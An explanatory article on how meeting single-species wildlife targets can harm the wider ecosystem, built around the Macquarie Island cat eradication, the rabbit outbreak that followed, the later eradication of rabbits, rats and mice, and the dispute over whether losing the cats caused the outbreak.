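# Side effects of single-species management targets on the wider ecosystem

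## How can meeting a target for one species harm others?

Between 1985 and 2000, wildlife managers killed every feral cat on Macquarie Island, an Australian World Heritage site in the Southern Ocean, to protect the seabirds that the cats were eating. Rabbit numbers then rose steeply, and the rabbits badly damaged the vegetation over large parts of the island. *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, 2009) attributes the outbreak to the loss of the cats, but other ecologists dispute this.

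The cat programme had a single-species target, a management goal stated as the number, absence or yield of one species. Other examples are a larger deer herd for hunters and the biggest catch that a fish stock can sustain. When the goal is to reduce a species, managers distinguish eradication, which removes every individual from an area, from control, which keeps numbers down and must continue.

A side effect is any change, harmful or beneficial, that an action causes outside its stated target, whether or not managers foresaw it. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island* (2009) describes the programme's consequences as "unintended and unplanned". Dowding, Murphy and colleagues object in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* (2009) that the 1996 cat plan noted that rabbits might increase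 and included a budget for a virus to control them. If removing the cats caused the increase in rabbits, that increase was a side effect in either case.

### Missed targets, bad counts and real successes

This kind of harm differs from two more familiar failures, one of which is simply missing the target. Managers on Macquarie also meant to control the rabbits, and from 1978 they released the Myxoma virus, which causes the rabbit disease myxomatosis, almost every year. This worked well for two decades. Dowding and colleagues report that the supply then became irregular, the laboratory made its last batch in October 2000, and none remained by 2006. Whatever part the cats played in the outbreak, rabbit control had failed because managers ran out of the virus.

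A population estimate can also change when the population has not, a problem that better counting would fix. The highest rabbit estimates on Macquarie Island depend on survey plots that researchers added after 2004. On the original plots alone, the counts for 2005 and 2006 were about half the 1978 level. The extra plots made the rabbit problem look bigger, but an agency could just as easily drop its worst plots and report that it had met its target.

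The cats, by contrast, really had been eradicated. If they had been keeping rabbit numbers down, more money for trapping or a more careful survey would not have saved the plants, and faster eradication would only have caused the damage sooner. The problem specific to single-species targets arises in cases like this one, where managers truly meet the target but harm a species they were not counting.

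### How an effect travels

Ecologists sort the members of an ecosystem into trophic levels, or positions in the food chain: plants at the bottom, then the herbivores that eat them, then predators. The apex predator is the top predator in a given place, and a mesopredator is a smaller predator that ranks below it. As Ritchie and Johnson (2009) point out in *Predator interactions, mesopredator release and biodiversity conservation*, both labels depend on which other predators are present. A coyote is a mesopredator where wolves live and may be the apex predator where they do not. An effect is direct when one species acts on another, and indirect when it passes through at least one species in between. Side effects are usually indirect, so a manager who watches only the target species can easily miss them.

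The best-known route is the trophic cascade, an effect that passes down a food chain. Sea otters eat sea urchins, and urchins eat kelp. Estes and colleagues reported in 1998 that where killer whales began eating otters, urchins multiplied and overgrazed the kelp. Predators can also start a cascade by frightening their prey. Dugongs and sea turtles forage less where there are tiger sharks, so the seagrass grows better. Ecologists have used the term loosely, so Ripple, Estes and colleagues proposed in *What is a Trophic Cascade?* (2016) that it be restricted to indirect effects that begin with a predator and spread downwards. Under their definition, the cascade need not start with the apex predator or reach the plants. If the loss of kelp then affects fish, they call that a knock-on effect and don't count it as part of the cascade.

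Mesopredator release is the rise of a smaller predator after a larger one declines or disappears. Burrows and colleagues (2003) found that an index of cat numbers at an Australian site doubled after dingoes were removed. Such a rise harms the smaller predator's prey, which may include the species managers hoped to help by removing the larger predator. Under the definition Ripple and colleagues propose, this harm to prey is itself a trophic cascade, so the two terms overlap.

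Species can also limit each other's numbers by competing for food or space, so removing one can let another increase. Ruscoe, Ramsey and colleagues (2011), in *Unexpected consequences of control*, tested this in New Zealand with four introduced mammals: stoats, possums, rats and mice. They measured the populations before and after control at several treated and untreated sites. Rats increased after the removal of possums, which are herbivores, and mice increased after the removal of rats. Controlling stoats, the top predator of the four, had no measurable effect on either rodent. Someone relying on a simple food chain would have expected side effects from controlling stoats rather than possums. This replicated field experiment is better evidence than most accounts of side effects, which rest on a single place before and after a change.

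Bernard-Verdier (2023) notes in *Tackling unintended consequences of invasive species removal* that control still often targets one species, although several invaders now usually occur together. Invasive plants and animals compete with one another, so an established invader can keep a newcomer out. Removing the established species may then cause a secondary invasion, in which another non-native species fills the gap.

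A predator that loses its usual food may switch to other prey. *Change in Diet of Stoats Following Poisoning of Rats* describes a New Zealand forest where managers dropped the poison 1080 from the air to kill possums. The poison also killed most of the ship rats, the stoats' main food. The number of stoats did not fall, and they switched from rats to birds. The birds may not have been worse off overall, since rats also raid nests and far fewer rats remained. The researchers considered the balance of benefit and risk unclear.

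Hyperpredation occurs when an abundant prey species sustains a predator that then destroys a rarer one. This happened on Macquarie Island a century before the cat programme. Cats were living wild there by 1820, yet the island's parakeet, a ground-nesting bird, remained plentiful for another sixty years. People released rabbits in the late 1870s, and the parakeet was extinct within little more than a decade. Taylor (1979) argues in *How the Macquarie Island Parakeet Became Extinct* that cats had been scarce because they had little food in winter, when most seabirds are away, until rabbits gave them something to eat all year. Cats then increased, as did the weka, a predatory flightless bird introduced from New Zealand, and the parakeets could not withstand both. This explanation fits the timing well, but it rests on the recollections of sealers and visiting naturalists, since nobody was counting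 cats in the 1880s.

Removing the abundant prey that sustains hyperpredation may increase predation on the rarer species instead of ending it. Managers faced this risk on Santa Cruz Island, off California. Feral pigs had drawn golden eagles to the island, where the eagles ate piglets and killed so many island foxes that the foxes nearly died out in the 1990s. Managers needed to remove both pigs and eagles to save the foxes, but a model of the three species indicated that if the pigs went first, the eagles might concentrate on the last foxes. Trappers therefore caught 44 eagles between 1999 and 2006, and hunters cleared the pigs at the end of that period. One pair of eagles escaped capture. Collins, Latta and Roemer (2009), in *Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?*, examined prey remains in this pair's nests and found that foxes rose from 17.5% of the pair's food by weight to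 51.5% after the pigs were gone. The evidence comes from one pair and one nesting attempt, as the researchers acknowledge, but the change is large and in the direction the model predicted.

(The vocabulary is not settled. Ballari, Kuebbing and Nuñez (2016), in *Potential problems of removing one invasive species at a time*, apply "hyperpredation" to this later stage too, when a predator deprived of its invasive prey turns on native animals. Keeping "switching" for that and "hyperpredation" for the earlier stage makes it easier to see that pigs can endanger foxes both by arriving and by leaving.)

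### What limits a population

Whether any of these effects occurs depends on what was limiting the species concerned. Predators limit its numbers under top-down control, while food or other resources limit them under bottom-up control. If a population was already short of food, removing a predator may change very little, because the animals the predator would have eaten starve or fail to breed instead.

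The same action can therefore have different results in different places. Frank and colleagues (2006) found that heavy fishing for cod and other bottom-dwelling fish in the Atlantic led to increases in small open-water fish, but only in northern regions. Further south, food supply appeared to determine their numbers. Ecologists once argued over whether predators or food supply control populations, and most now accept that both usually do so at once. The relative strength of each in a given place is still unsettled and is harder to measure.

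These effects are hard to measure in advance. Ripple and colleagues observe that a trophic cascade is invisible as long as the number of predators stays the same. Researchers detect one by observing what changes when predators arrive or disappear, or by comparing places with and without them. Managers who have neither kind of record may not learn how strongly predators affect other species until they have disrupted that link.

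According to *Viewing invasive species removal in a whole-ecosystem context* (Zavaleta, Hobbs and Mooney, 2001), removing an invasive species is more likely to harm other species when an ecosystem has many interacting invaders, or when an invader has been present so long that it has eliminated native species and taken over their role. In the second case, the remaining native species may depend on the invader.

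### Why managers use single-species targets

Agencies manage one species at a time mostly for practical reasons. It is clear what it means for an island to have no cats, or for a boat to have landed more than its quota, but "a healthy ecosystem" is hard to measure and harder to enforce. Single-species targets also fit the way conservation is funded. The Australian Antarctic Division notes that funding typically limits agencies to step-by-step eradications, and suggests that larger and more comprehensive programmes might cost less in the long run.

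Another attraction of eradication is that the work ends once the species is gone. Island Conservation (2026), a nonprofit organisation that removes invasive species from islands, contrasts it with continuing control, which is costly and leaves native wildlife under threat. This is a real advantage, but the rest of the ecosystem may keep changing after the target species is permanently gone.

Managers can often tackle only one invasive species at a time, as Ballari and colleagues note. Dowding and colleagues report that this was the case on Macquarie Island. When the cats needed to be removed, nobody had a technique for eradicating rabbits or rodents from an island of that size, so even unlimited funds would not have made it possible to eradicate them all at once. By most accounts, removing the cats was necessary. A 1977 estimate had them killing about 60,000 seabirds a year, and researchers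 had implicated them in the extinction of two land birds found nowhere else. When a species does that much damage, removing it can be worthwhile even if this causes some harm elsewhere, because the damage continues while managers wait for a complete plan.

People who remove cats from an island usually do it to bring back the seabirds. Prior, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *When does invasive species removal lead to ecological recovery?*, reviewed 151 studies and found that in 31% of cases the ecosystem did not recover or something in it got worse. That figure combines disappointing results with harmful ones, so it is not a rate of side effects. It does show that reducing an invader does not always restore what it damaged. Complete eradication did not make recovery any more likely than removing at least 90% of the invaders, so it is a poor guide to how the rest of the ecosystem has fared.

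### Compared with what, and harmful by whose values?

Two questions decide whether a case belongs among the harms of single-species management, and accounts of the famous cases often pass over both.

One is what would have happened otherwise. To call a change an effect is to compare it with a baseline, the state or course of events against which someone measures it. On Macquarie the choice matters a great deal. Rabbits peaked at about 130,000 in 1978, fell to about 20,000 under the virus, and the vegetation had substantially recovered within ten years. Set beside the green island of 2000, the island of 2006 looks devastated. Set beside 1978, it looks like a return to an earlier bad state. Neither comparison isolates the effect of removing the cats. For that one would need to know how the island would have looked with the cats still there and the virus running out, and nobody could observe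 that. (Designers of impact measures, formulas that penalise an AI agent for changing the world, have to choose a baseline too.)

People can also disagree about whether a change is harmful. Rabbits damaged Macquarie's plants, but over the same period its birds gained. Grey petrels were breeding there by May 2000 after an absence of more than 80 years. Dowding and colleagues criticise Bergstrom and colleagues for considering the damage to plants but not the gains for birds. An ecologist can estimate the loss of tussock and the gain in petrels, but combining them into an overall result requires a judgement about what each is worth.

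Such judgements also shape what managers are willing to do. In the Channel Islands, which include Santa Cruz, golden eagles were killing the foxes, but people valued the eagles too. UC Davis' *Fox or Eagle* explains that the foxes were vanishing, while golden eagles are not endangered, although federal laws protect them. When the last eagles proved hard to trap, some conservation biologists advocated shooting them. Managers never did, and instead sent up helicopters with net guns to capture them alive.

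## What happened on Macquarie Island?

Macquarie Island covers 12,785 hectares about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica. Seabirds, penguins and seals crowd onto it to breed because that part of the Southern Ocean has little other land. Sealers found the island in July 1810 and had killed nearly all its fur seals within 15 years. According to *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016), rats and mice came ashore by accident, and people probably released cats on purpose by 1815. Other accounts put the cats' arrival a few years later. Sealers introduced rabbits for food in 1878.

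(Springer managed the project that eventually removed the rabbits, rats and mice, and also co-wrote the critique by Dowding and colleagues. This makes Springer the best-informed source on the later eradication, though hardly a neutral one.)

### Rabbits, fleas and a virus

Dowding and colleagues report that the rabbit population peaked in 1950, the mid-1960s and the late 1970s, and varied between about 50,000 and 150,000 from 1956 to 1978. *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, by Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, quotes two botanists who by 1960 were predicting that the island's grassland was "doomed to destruction". Managers tried poison and other methods through the 1950s and 1960s but didn't reduce the rabbits much.

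The Myxoma virus was far more effective. Fleas carry it between rabbits, so managers released the European rabbit flea in 1968 and the virus ten years later. Staff spread the virus by shooting live rabbits with air-gun pellets soaked in it. They had to repeat this nearly every year because the virus never became established. During the 1980s rabbit numbers fell to about 20,000.

Copson and Whinam (1998), in *Response of Vegetation on Subantarctic Macquarie Island to Reduced Rabbit Grazing*, followed 32 plant species as rabbit grazing declined. At first the plants grew more lushly. After two or three years, the abundance of different species began to change. After eight to ten years, some species had appeared on the study sites for the first time and others had disappeared, so the vegetation recovered without returning to a fixed earlier state.

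### Cats and seabirds

Fewer rabbits meant less food for the cats. According to the Australian Antarctic Division, the cats switched to native seabirds and were doing significant harm by the mid-1980s. But the estimate of 60,000 seabirds killed a year dates from the early 1970s, before the virus, when rabbits were plentiful, so the cats were already a serious threat to the birds. The virus seems to have made it worse. Brothers and Bone (2008), in *The response of burrow-nesting petrels and other vulnerable bird species*, think predation on petrels intensified when myxomatosis reduced the cats' other food.

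Petrels spend most of their lives over the open ocean and nest in burrows, which they usually enter at night. This protects them from skuas, large predatory seabirds that hunt by day, but not from cats or rats. According to researchers writing in The Conversation, cats ate an estimated 11,000 white-headed petrels a year in the 1970s, and only 15% of that species' nests produced a fledged chick. Eventually the cats ran short of seabirds as well. By 1997 rabbits were the only dominant item in their diet, according to Bergstrom and colleagues.

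Sources date the cat programme differently because it grew in stages. Control began in 1975 and continued with varying effort. The Antarctic Division dates the eradication programme from 1985, while Springer describes a separate, federally funded project that began in 1998 and completed the eradication. Most accounts date the last cat's death to 2000, though Bergstrom and colleagues date the eradication to 2001. Managers had already cleared the island of wekas by 1989.

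Some seabirds began to return before the last cat was dead. Brothers and Bone report that periods of intensive searching from 1976 onwards found no sign of grey petrels breeding until 1993. That year they found 11 occupied burrows and four dead adults that cats had chewed and may have killed. In 1999 they found 12 burrows, from which perhaps four chicks had fledged. They suggest that the petrels were unlikely to breed successfully until cats became scarce in 1997 or 1998. They estimate that the species was absent for over a century, which is longer than Dowding and colleagues estimate.

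Blue petrels had survived only on rock stacks off the coast. In November 1999 Brothers and Bone found a new colony of about 20 burrows on the main island, close to a stack that rats had never reached. At another stack, Langdon Point, they saw the first evidence of blue petrels successfully rearing chicks. Rats had disappeared from that stack, which Brothers and Bone attribute to the cold in July 1995, the coldest month since records began in 1948. Removing the cats helped the seabirds, but the blue petrels' recovery also depended on escaping rats.

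### The damage after the cats were gone

Bergstrom and colleagues drew on rabbit counts, vegetation plots and satellite images. Parks staff had counted rabbits in marked areas for decades, and the counts rose steeply after 2000. Because survey plots were added, the size of the peak is uncertain. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Managing the cost of pest eradication* gives a peak of about 150,000 in 2005, while Springer puts the peak in 2006. Numbers were falling again in 2008 and 2009, even though the island by then had no cats and no fresh supplies of the virus.

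*Changes in vegetation on Macquarie Island 2000 to 2007* (Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, 2012) is the data record for the vegetation work and describes its method. In the summer of 2000–01, one of the team marked out 18 plots of 25 square metres in a range of vegetation types. In five random one-metre squares within each plot, she estimated by eye how much ground each kind of plant covered, then averaged the results. She and three colleagues repeated this in April 2007. They also recorded bare ground and dead vegetation.

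To extend the findings to the whole island, the team compared a satellite image from December 2000 with one from March 2007. They averaged the pixels of the much sharper second image to match the 25-metre resolution of the first, and corrected both images for terrain, lighting and atmosphere. Rabbits had affected 36% of the island's land to some degree, and 17.5% showed moderate to severe change, according to a University of Waikato account of the study. In places, short grazed "lawns" had replaced a mixture of tall plants, and the invasive grass *Poa annua* had spread.

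This is good evidence that the vegetation deteriorated. Some of the difference between the images may be seasonal, since one dates from early summer and the other from early autumn, but a change of season is very unlikely to turn tall tussock into lawn. The comparisons measure what rabbits did to the plants between 2000 and 2007, which Dowding and colleagues largely accept. But both comparisons start when the cats were already gone or nearly gone, so they do not show why there were so many rabbits.

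Rabbits also harmed the birds that the cat programme was meant to help. They dug into petrel burrows and left the occupants exposed to skuas. In the 1999–2000 season, Brothers and Bone surveyed 66 colonies of sooty shearwaters, another burrowing seabird, and found severe rabbit damage at 23 and lighter damage at 12 more. One colony on the south coast had shrunk from about 500 burrows in the late 1970s to 53. Cats were still on the island that season, so this damage began before they were eradicated.

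Rabbits also worsened hillside erosion, which led to landslides. One landslide killed hundreds of king penguins at Lusitania Bay, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island’s astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits* (2024). By 2009 Tasmania had listed four of the island's plant species as endangered, so Bergstrom and colleagues were wary of assuming that the vegetation would recover fully, as it had after earlier peaks in rabbit numbers.

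### Removing rabbits, rats and mice together

In late 2004, the Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service began planning to remove the three remaining mammals. A team had cleared Norway rats from Campbell Island, south of New Zealand, in 2001, which suggested that large, remote islands could now be cleared. But the largest islands previously cleared of ship rats and house mice covered only about 1,000 and 800 hectares, respectively. Planners chose to target all three species at once because the same poisoned bait would kill them all, and one operation would be cheaper than three.

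In June 2007, the Tasmanian and federal governments committed A$24.7 million to eradicating the island's rabbits, rats and mice. Helicopters would drop cereal bait containing brodifacoum, a rodent poison, over the entire island. The planners expected the bait to kill every rat and mouse and more than 99% of the rabbits. Hunters with dogs would then look for the surviving rabbits, because if even one in a thousand survived, well over a hundred would be left to breed.

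The first baiting attempt failed. The team had to work in winter, before most of the wildlife returned to breed, but the ship was late and baiting did not start until 2 June 2010. Low cloud and high winds then grounded the helicopters for three weeks. The team gave up around 20 July, having baited about 8% of the island. The baiting still killed many native birds, mainly scavengers that fed on poisoned carcasses. Searchers found 960 dead birds.

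The federal environment department responded to these deaths by commissioning a review, which concluded that abandoning the project would harm the ecosystem more than continuing it. The project's environmental impact statement had predicted the deaths, and managers had accepted them in advance. Kris Carlyon, a Tasmanian government wildlife biologist, later called them "a price we were prepared to pay".

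Before baiting again, the team tried to reduce the number of birds the bait would kill. In February 2011 they released a second rabbit virus, rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, on 200 kilograms of grated carrot at ten sites. It killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits, which left far fewer to eat the bait and poison the birds that scavenged them. The team had to release the virus early enough for the carcasses to disappear before the bait fell, but not so early that the plants would grow back and surviving rabbits might ignore the bait.

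Better weather allowed the helicopters to cover the whole island twice in May and June 2011, and the team baited some areas a third time. Searchers recovered 1,464 carcasses, or 0.11 per hectare, compared with about 0.93 per hectare baited in 2010, even though they searched harder in 2011. Springer credits the virus with most of this improvement. A separate team buried carcasses to keep them from scavengers, but Springer thinks this achieved little because scavengers had usually reached the carcasses first. The comparison between years is rough, since the area baited in 2010 may not have been typical of the island.

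Hunters started work in August 2011 with detection dogs, traps and spotlights. They had prepared for three years of hunting, but the virus and bait had left almost no rabbits. The team killed 13, including a litter of four in November 2011, and found no more. Staff then spent two more years checking, and dogs trained to find rodents joined them in 2013. By March 2014 the searchers had logged more than 92,000 kilometres.

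Officials declared the project a success in April 2014, a year ahead of schedule. It cost about A$20 million, which was under budget. Bergstrom's team and its critics disagree about whether any of that money counts as a cost of removing the cats. The island remains vulnerable to new arrivals. Staff found mouse droppings in cargo delivered after the baiting, and in 2014 a mouse reached the cargo area in Hobart, Tasmania, shortly before a supply voyage.

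### How far the island has recovered

Plants responded first. Botanists who returned to long-term study sites in the summers of 2012–13 and 2013–14 found that native vegetation had recovered substantially in extent and diversity. The dominant tussock grass, *Poa foliosa*, was growing back, as were large-leaved herbs that rabbits had grazed heavily. A rarer tussock, *Poa litorosa*, had spread beyond the few places where it used to grow. Springer also reports anecdotal evidence of more spiders and moths, and says a lack of money limited systematic monitoring.

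In 2024 Carlyon and Aleks Terauds of the Antarctic Division, who had both studied the island before the eradication, walked its length and back over ten days. Carlyon described tussocks twice his height on slopes that used to be exposed, though this is an eyewitness account rather than a survey. The tussock should also help the albatrosses that nest on these slopes by giving them shelter. *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output* describes early signs that albatrosses were breeding more often and more successfully. It also notes that about 37% of black-browed albatrosses nest where a slower-growing tussock dominates, so their habitat may take longer to recover.

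The best data are for burrowing petrels. Surveyors covered the whole island in 2017 and 2018 and compared the results with surveys from the 1970s. The table combines the researchers' figures in The Conversation with those in *The recovery of burrowing petrels on Macquarie Island following invasive predator control*, a summary from the NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub, an Australian government research programme.

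| Species | Before the eradications | Breeding pairs in the recent survey | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic prion | Survived mainly on the high, barren interior | About 160,000 | About 1% |
| White-headed petrel | 15% of nests fledged chicks in the 1970s | About 12,500–12,800 | About 1% |
| Blue petrel | 500–600 pairs, all on offshore stacks | About 5,500 | Over 10% |
| Grey petrel | None breeding | About 250 | Over 10% |

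White-headed petrels now fledge chicks from about 80% of their nests. The researchers judged that this species no longer belonged on Tasmania's list of vulnerable species, and that grey petrels would no longer qualify as endangered there if their population kept growing at the same rate until 2026. All four species still occupy a tiny fraction of the island. Nobody knows how many of these birds lived there before 1810, so their recovery can't be measured against the original population.

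The totals are less useful than the growth rates. Brothers and Bone estimated that there were about 56,700 pairs of Antarctic prions in 1999. Growth of 1% a year would have raised that to only about 68,000 by 2017, far below the recent survey's 160,000. The recent survey used new technology and new methods of analysis, which probably explain most of the gap, so comparing the two totals would greatly overstate how many birds the eradications added.

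Of the scavengers and predators that the baiting killed, northern giant petrels and kelp gulls were recovering by the time Springer wrote, but brown skuas were not. Springer expected skua numbers to settle below their earlier level, because rabbits had supported more skuas on the island's plateau than it could otherwise feed. Skuas had become skilled at hunting rabbits. *Research reveals flow-on effect of invasive mammal eradication on remote Macquarie Island*, from the University of Tasmania's marine and Antarctic institute (IMAS), describes some working in pairs to dig out a burrow and catch the young as they fled. Toby Travers, who led that research, studied how the poisoning and the loss of prey affected the skuas, and how the skuas then put more pressure on native species.

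## Did removing the cats cause the rabbit outbreak?

Rabbit numbers peaked about five years after the last cat died. In a 2009 study, Bergstrom and colleagues concluded that the loss of the cats had caused the increase. Later that year, Dowding and colleagues challenged this in the same journal. They proposed some combination of four causes: fewer releases of the Myxoma virus, plentiful food after 20 years of plant regrowth, the loss of the cats, and a variable climate. In a reply printed alongside, Bergstrom and colleagues offered new calculations and stood by their conclusion.

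The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The critics say the original study attributed the outbreak "solely" to the cats' removal, yet they list the removal among their own four causes. Bergstrom's team accepts that other factors might have played a role. Their main disagreement is over whether cats were holding rabbit numbers down in the years before the eradication. If they weren't, the outbreak was mostly the result of a virus shortage, and Macquarie is a poor example of a side effect.

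### How much virus was there?

No new virus was available between early 1999 and late 2000, so staff concentrated on the places where rabbits were doing the most damage. The last batch expired in April 2002, but staff kept using it until 2006, over smaller and smaller areas. Dowding and colleagues add that in some areas releases were often followed by few signs of a disease outbreak. Blood samples from 2004 contained antibodies to the virus, which meant that many rabbits had survived infection.

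In reply, Bergstrom and colleagues cited the parks service's records of how many rabbits staff had hit with virus-soaked pellets each year. The number dropped in 2000 but was generally within or above the earlier range in later years. They also objected that their critics had no data showing the virus had become less effective.

Neither the hit counts nor the antibody tests settle the matter. The counts include hits with expired doses, so they measure effort better than infection. The critics admitted that the antibodies did not prove that the virus had weakened or the rabbits had become resistant. Springer, one of the critics, was less careful in 2016 and cited the same kind of blood tests as evidence of resistance.

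### How the models treated the virus

The main technical objection is that Bergstrom's team treated the virus as either present or absent in the original study's statistics, and as equally effective whenever it was present. A year of widespread releases therefore counted the same as a year in which staff used old stock in a few places.

The team had analysed two sets of rabbit counts. The longer set began in 1974, before the virus arrived, and in it the best predictors of rabbit numbers were the virus and rainfall. Dowding and colleagues point out that cats became a significant predictor (one whose link with rabbit numbers is unlikely to be chance) only in the shorter set, where the virus was no longer a variable because the years before it arrived were left out. With the virus "present" throughout that set, the analysis could not attribute any change in rabbit numbers to it, and the effect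 of its decline could easily be mistaken for an effect of losing the cats.

Bergstrom and colleagues replied that they had not neglected the virus. They had held it constant in their model because they wanted to know what removing the cats did while the virus was in use. However, the virus may not have been constant on the island itself.

They also built two new models for 1991 to 2006 that estimate rabbit numbers from whether there were cats and how many virus hits staff made each year. One uses the lower estimates of the rabbit population, and the other uses the higher estimates, which include the plots added after 2004.

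With the lower estimates, the team attributed an increase of about 20,000 rabbits to the cats' removal. The virus also had a significant effect, which the team called small. With the higher estimates, the team attributed an increase of about 40,000 rabbits to the cats' removal and found no significant effect from the virus.

Calling the virus's effect "small" is misleading, because the first model's figure for the virus, −0.00034, is the effect of hitting a single rabbit, whereas its figure for the cats, +0.165, is the effect of losing every cat. Both figures are base-10 logarithms, so losing the cats meant about 46% more rabbits, and 1,000 virus hits in a year meant about 54% fewer. Around 490 hits would offset the entire effect of losing the cats. The scale on the team's chart of yearly hits runs to 1,600, so a busy year could easily have 490 more hits than a year with no working virus.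 In the model with the higher estimates, the virus effect per hit is slightly larger, but it is not statistically significant because it is less certain.

The results also depend on an assumption about 2003 to 2006. Because the last batch of virus had expired, the team set the number of hits in each of those years to 1, whatever staff had recorded, and assumed that every earlier hit had been equally effective. This was a reasonable concession to the critics, but it left only 2001 and 2002 as evidence of what happened without cats while the virus still worked, and by then the stock was ageing. The team still treated cats as either present or absent, although they had become scarce two or three years before the last one died. If anything, that would make their effect look smaller than it was.

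### Had cats ever held rabbits down?

Cats had lived on Macquarie for about 60 years when rabbits arrived, but the rabbits still flourished. Rabbits were also abundant in the 1970s, when nobody was controlling cats effectively. Copson, Brothers and Skira (1981), in *Distribution and Abundance of the Rabbit, Oryctolagus cuniculus (L.)*, reported that predation killed many young rabbits every year in that period, yet numbers still peaked in the summer of 1977–78 after good breeding seasons. Dowding and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that cats ever controlled rabbits effectively.

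Bergstrom and colleagues replied that the cats had once had far more seabirds to eat. As the seabirds disappeared, the cats came to depend on rabbits, so their failure to control rabbits in the 1880s or the 1970s is weak evidence about their effect in the 1990s. Springer repeated the objection in 2016 without addressing this plausible answer. But evidence that cats mostly ate rabbits doesn't show that they ate enough to control the rabbit population.

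The original study estimated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, which was all or most of the rabbits then on the island. The critics objected that this estimate ignored breeding. In the 1974–75 season, each breeding female produced an average of 19.3 young, so even 2,000 females could produce almost 40,000 a year. The reply to the critics does not address this objection.

The number of births doesn't settle the question either, because most young rabbits die. *Cats, Rabbits, Birds, and Viruses, Oh My!*, Soucy's mathematical study based on Macquarie, cites first-year mortality of up to 90% in wild rabbits. At that rate, only about 4,000 of the 40,000 would survive their first year. Cats that ate several thousand rabbits could then make a real difference to the population, but only if those rabbits would otherwise have lived.

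The critics suggest an explanation that fits most of these facts. In semi-arid Australia, predators can control a sparse rabbit population but not a dense one. On Macquarie, the virus may have reduced the rabbits enough for the cats to keep them scarce during the 1980s and 1990s. Cats would then have had little effect on rabbit numbers in the 1970s but an important effect by 2000. Dowding and colleagues say there is no evidence for or against this, and the reply does not test it directly.

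Cats and the virus together may also have reduced rabbit numbers by more than the sum of their separate effects. Myxomatosis blinds rabbits, which probably makes them easier to catch, so cats may have killed some that would have recovered.

Soucy's equations show how the opposite could happen. A disease spreads when each infected animal infects more than one other on average, a number that epidemiologists call R₀. For a fixed number of cats, C, Soucy obtains:

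R₀ = βK(1 − pC/α) / (qC + μ)

β is the rate at which an infected rabbit passes on the disease, K is the number of rabbits the island can support, α is their growth rate, and μ is the death rate of infected rabbits. p and q are the rates at which cats catch healthy and infected rabbits. More cats make the top of the fraction smaller because they leave fewer rabbits to infect, and the bottom larger because they kill infected rabbits sooner. Removing cats could therefore have helped the virus to spread, at least while there was enough virus. The equations don't establish which interaction was stronger on the island.

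### Food and weather

Dowding and colleagues think the regrown plants almost certainly helped rabbits increase so quickly. The new models in the reply include no measure of food, so they cannot rule this out. But the plants had largely recovered by the late 1980s, and rabbits stayed scarce for about another decade. Food therefore better explains how fast and how far rabbit numbers could rise than why they began to rise.

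Autumns were also warmer than average in four of the six years after 2001, which may have helped young rabbits survive. The critics took this point from the original study. Bergstrom's team replied that it had examined a wide range of climate variables, and autumn rainfall does not appear in the best-fitting versions of its new models. Warm autumns may have contributed to the outbreak, but there is little evidence about how much.

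### Two controls lost together

In *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact*, Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014) compared rabbit counts made through binoculars with counts from a thermal camera and found that the observers had missed more than half the rabbits. They used the comparison to correct the whole series back to 1974. Springer co-wrote the paper and Bergstrom commented on a draft, so people from both sides of the dispute contributed. The table shows the corrected estimates alongside what was happening to the cats and the virus.

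| Years | Cats | Virus | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | Present | None until December 1978 | Peak of about 355,000 in 1977 |
| 1979–95 | Present | Releases almost every year | Fell to 20,000–30,000 within ten years |
| 1996–98 | Under intensive control | Releases almost every year | Beginning to rise slowly |
| 1999–2000 | Nearly gone | No new stock for most of the period | Rising |
| 2001–02 | Gone | Last batch, expiring in April 2002 | Rising fast |
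| 2003–06 | Gone | Expired stock, over shrinking areas | Peak of about 222,000 in 2005, then a fall |
| 2007–10 | Gone | None | About 136,000 in 2010 |

Two possible causes changed at nearly the same time, so their effects are confounded and the data cannot show how much each contributed. If the laboratory had kept supplying the virus until 2006, there would have been several years with a working virus but no cats. A rabbit outbreak in those years would have been clear evidence that removing the cats was the cause.

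Bergstrom and colleagues acknowledged that they could not estimate how cats and the virus interacted because they had no data from a period with neither. Later years had neither, but they were not a clean test because rabbits had already stripped much of the vegetation. Terauds and colleagues think a shortage of food probably caused the decline in rabbits after 2005.

The outbreak is hard to blame on the loss of the cats alone. In the 1970s, with cats and no virus, the island had more rabbits than at any time after the cats were gone. Rabbit numbers collapsed when the virus arrived, while the cats were still there. Running out of virus would probably have led to an outbreak eventually even if the cats had been left alone, though perhaps a smaller or slower one, because by then the cats relied more on rabbits. In the revised counts, the 2005 peak was only about three-fifths of the 1977 peak,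 which contradicts the original claim that rabbits had returned to their pre-virus level.

The late 1990s provide better evidence that the cats affected rabbit numbers. *How the feral cats of Australia's sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island were successfully eradicated*, published by the secretariat of the Agreement on the Conservation of Albatrosses and Petrels (ACAP), describes how the effort against cats intensified for two years before the dedicated eradication programme began in 1998. Rabbit numbers seem to have begun rising around then, so a virus shortage that started in 1999 cannot explain the start of the increase.

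The dates are too imprecise to put much weight on this. Terauds and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through patchy monthly counts, which can make a sudden rise look earlier and more gradual. Whinam, Fitzgerald and colleagues, in *Thirty years of vegetation dynamics in response to a fluctuating rabbit population*, place the end of the low counts in 2001–02. Bradshaw (2004), who returned to the island's Cabbage Cove after two years away, also suspected a fairly large increase since 2002. The speed of the rise is uncertain too. Terauds and colleagues report growth of about 20% a year from 2000 to 2005 and a fivefold increase from 2001 to 2006, but growth of 20% a year multiplies a population by only about 2.5 in five years.

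According to *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output*, rabbit numbers peaked in the north of the island in 2005 and in the middle and south about four and a half years later. The loss of cats across the whole island does not by itself explain that delay, but uneven virus releases or local differences in food might.

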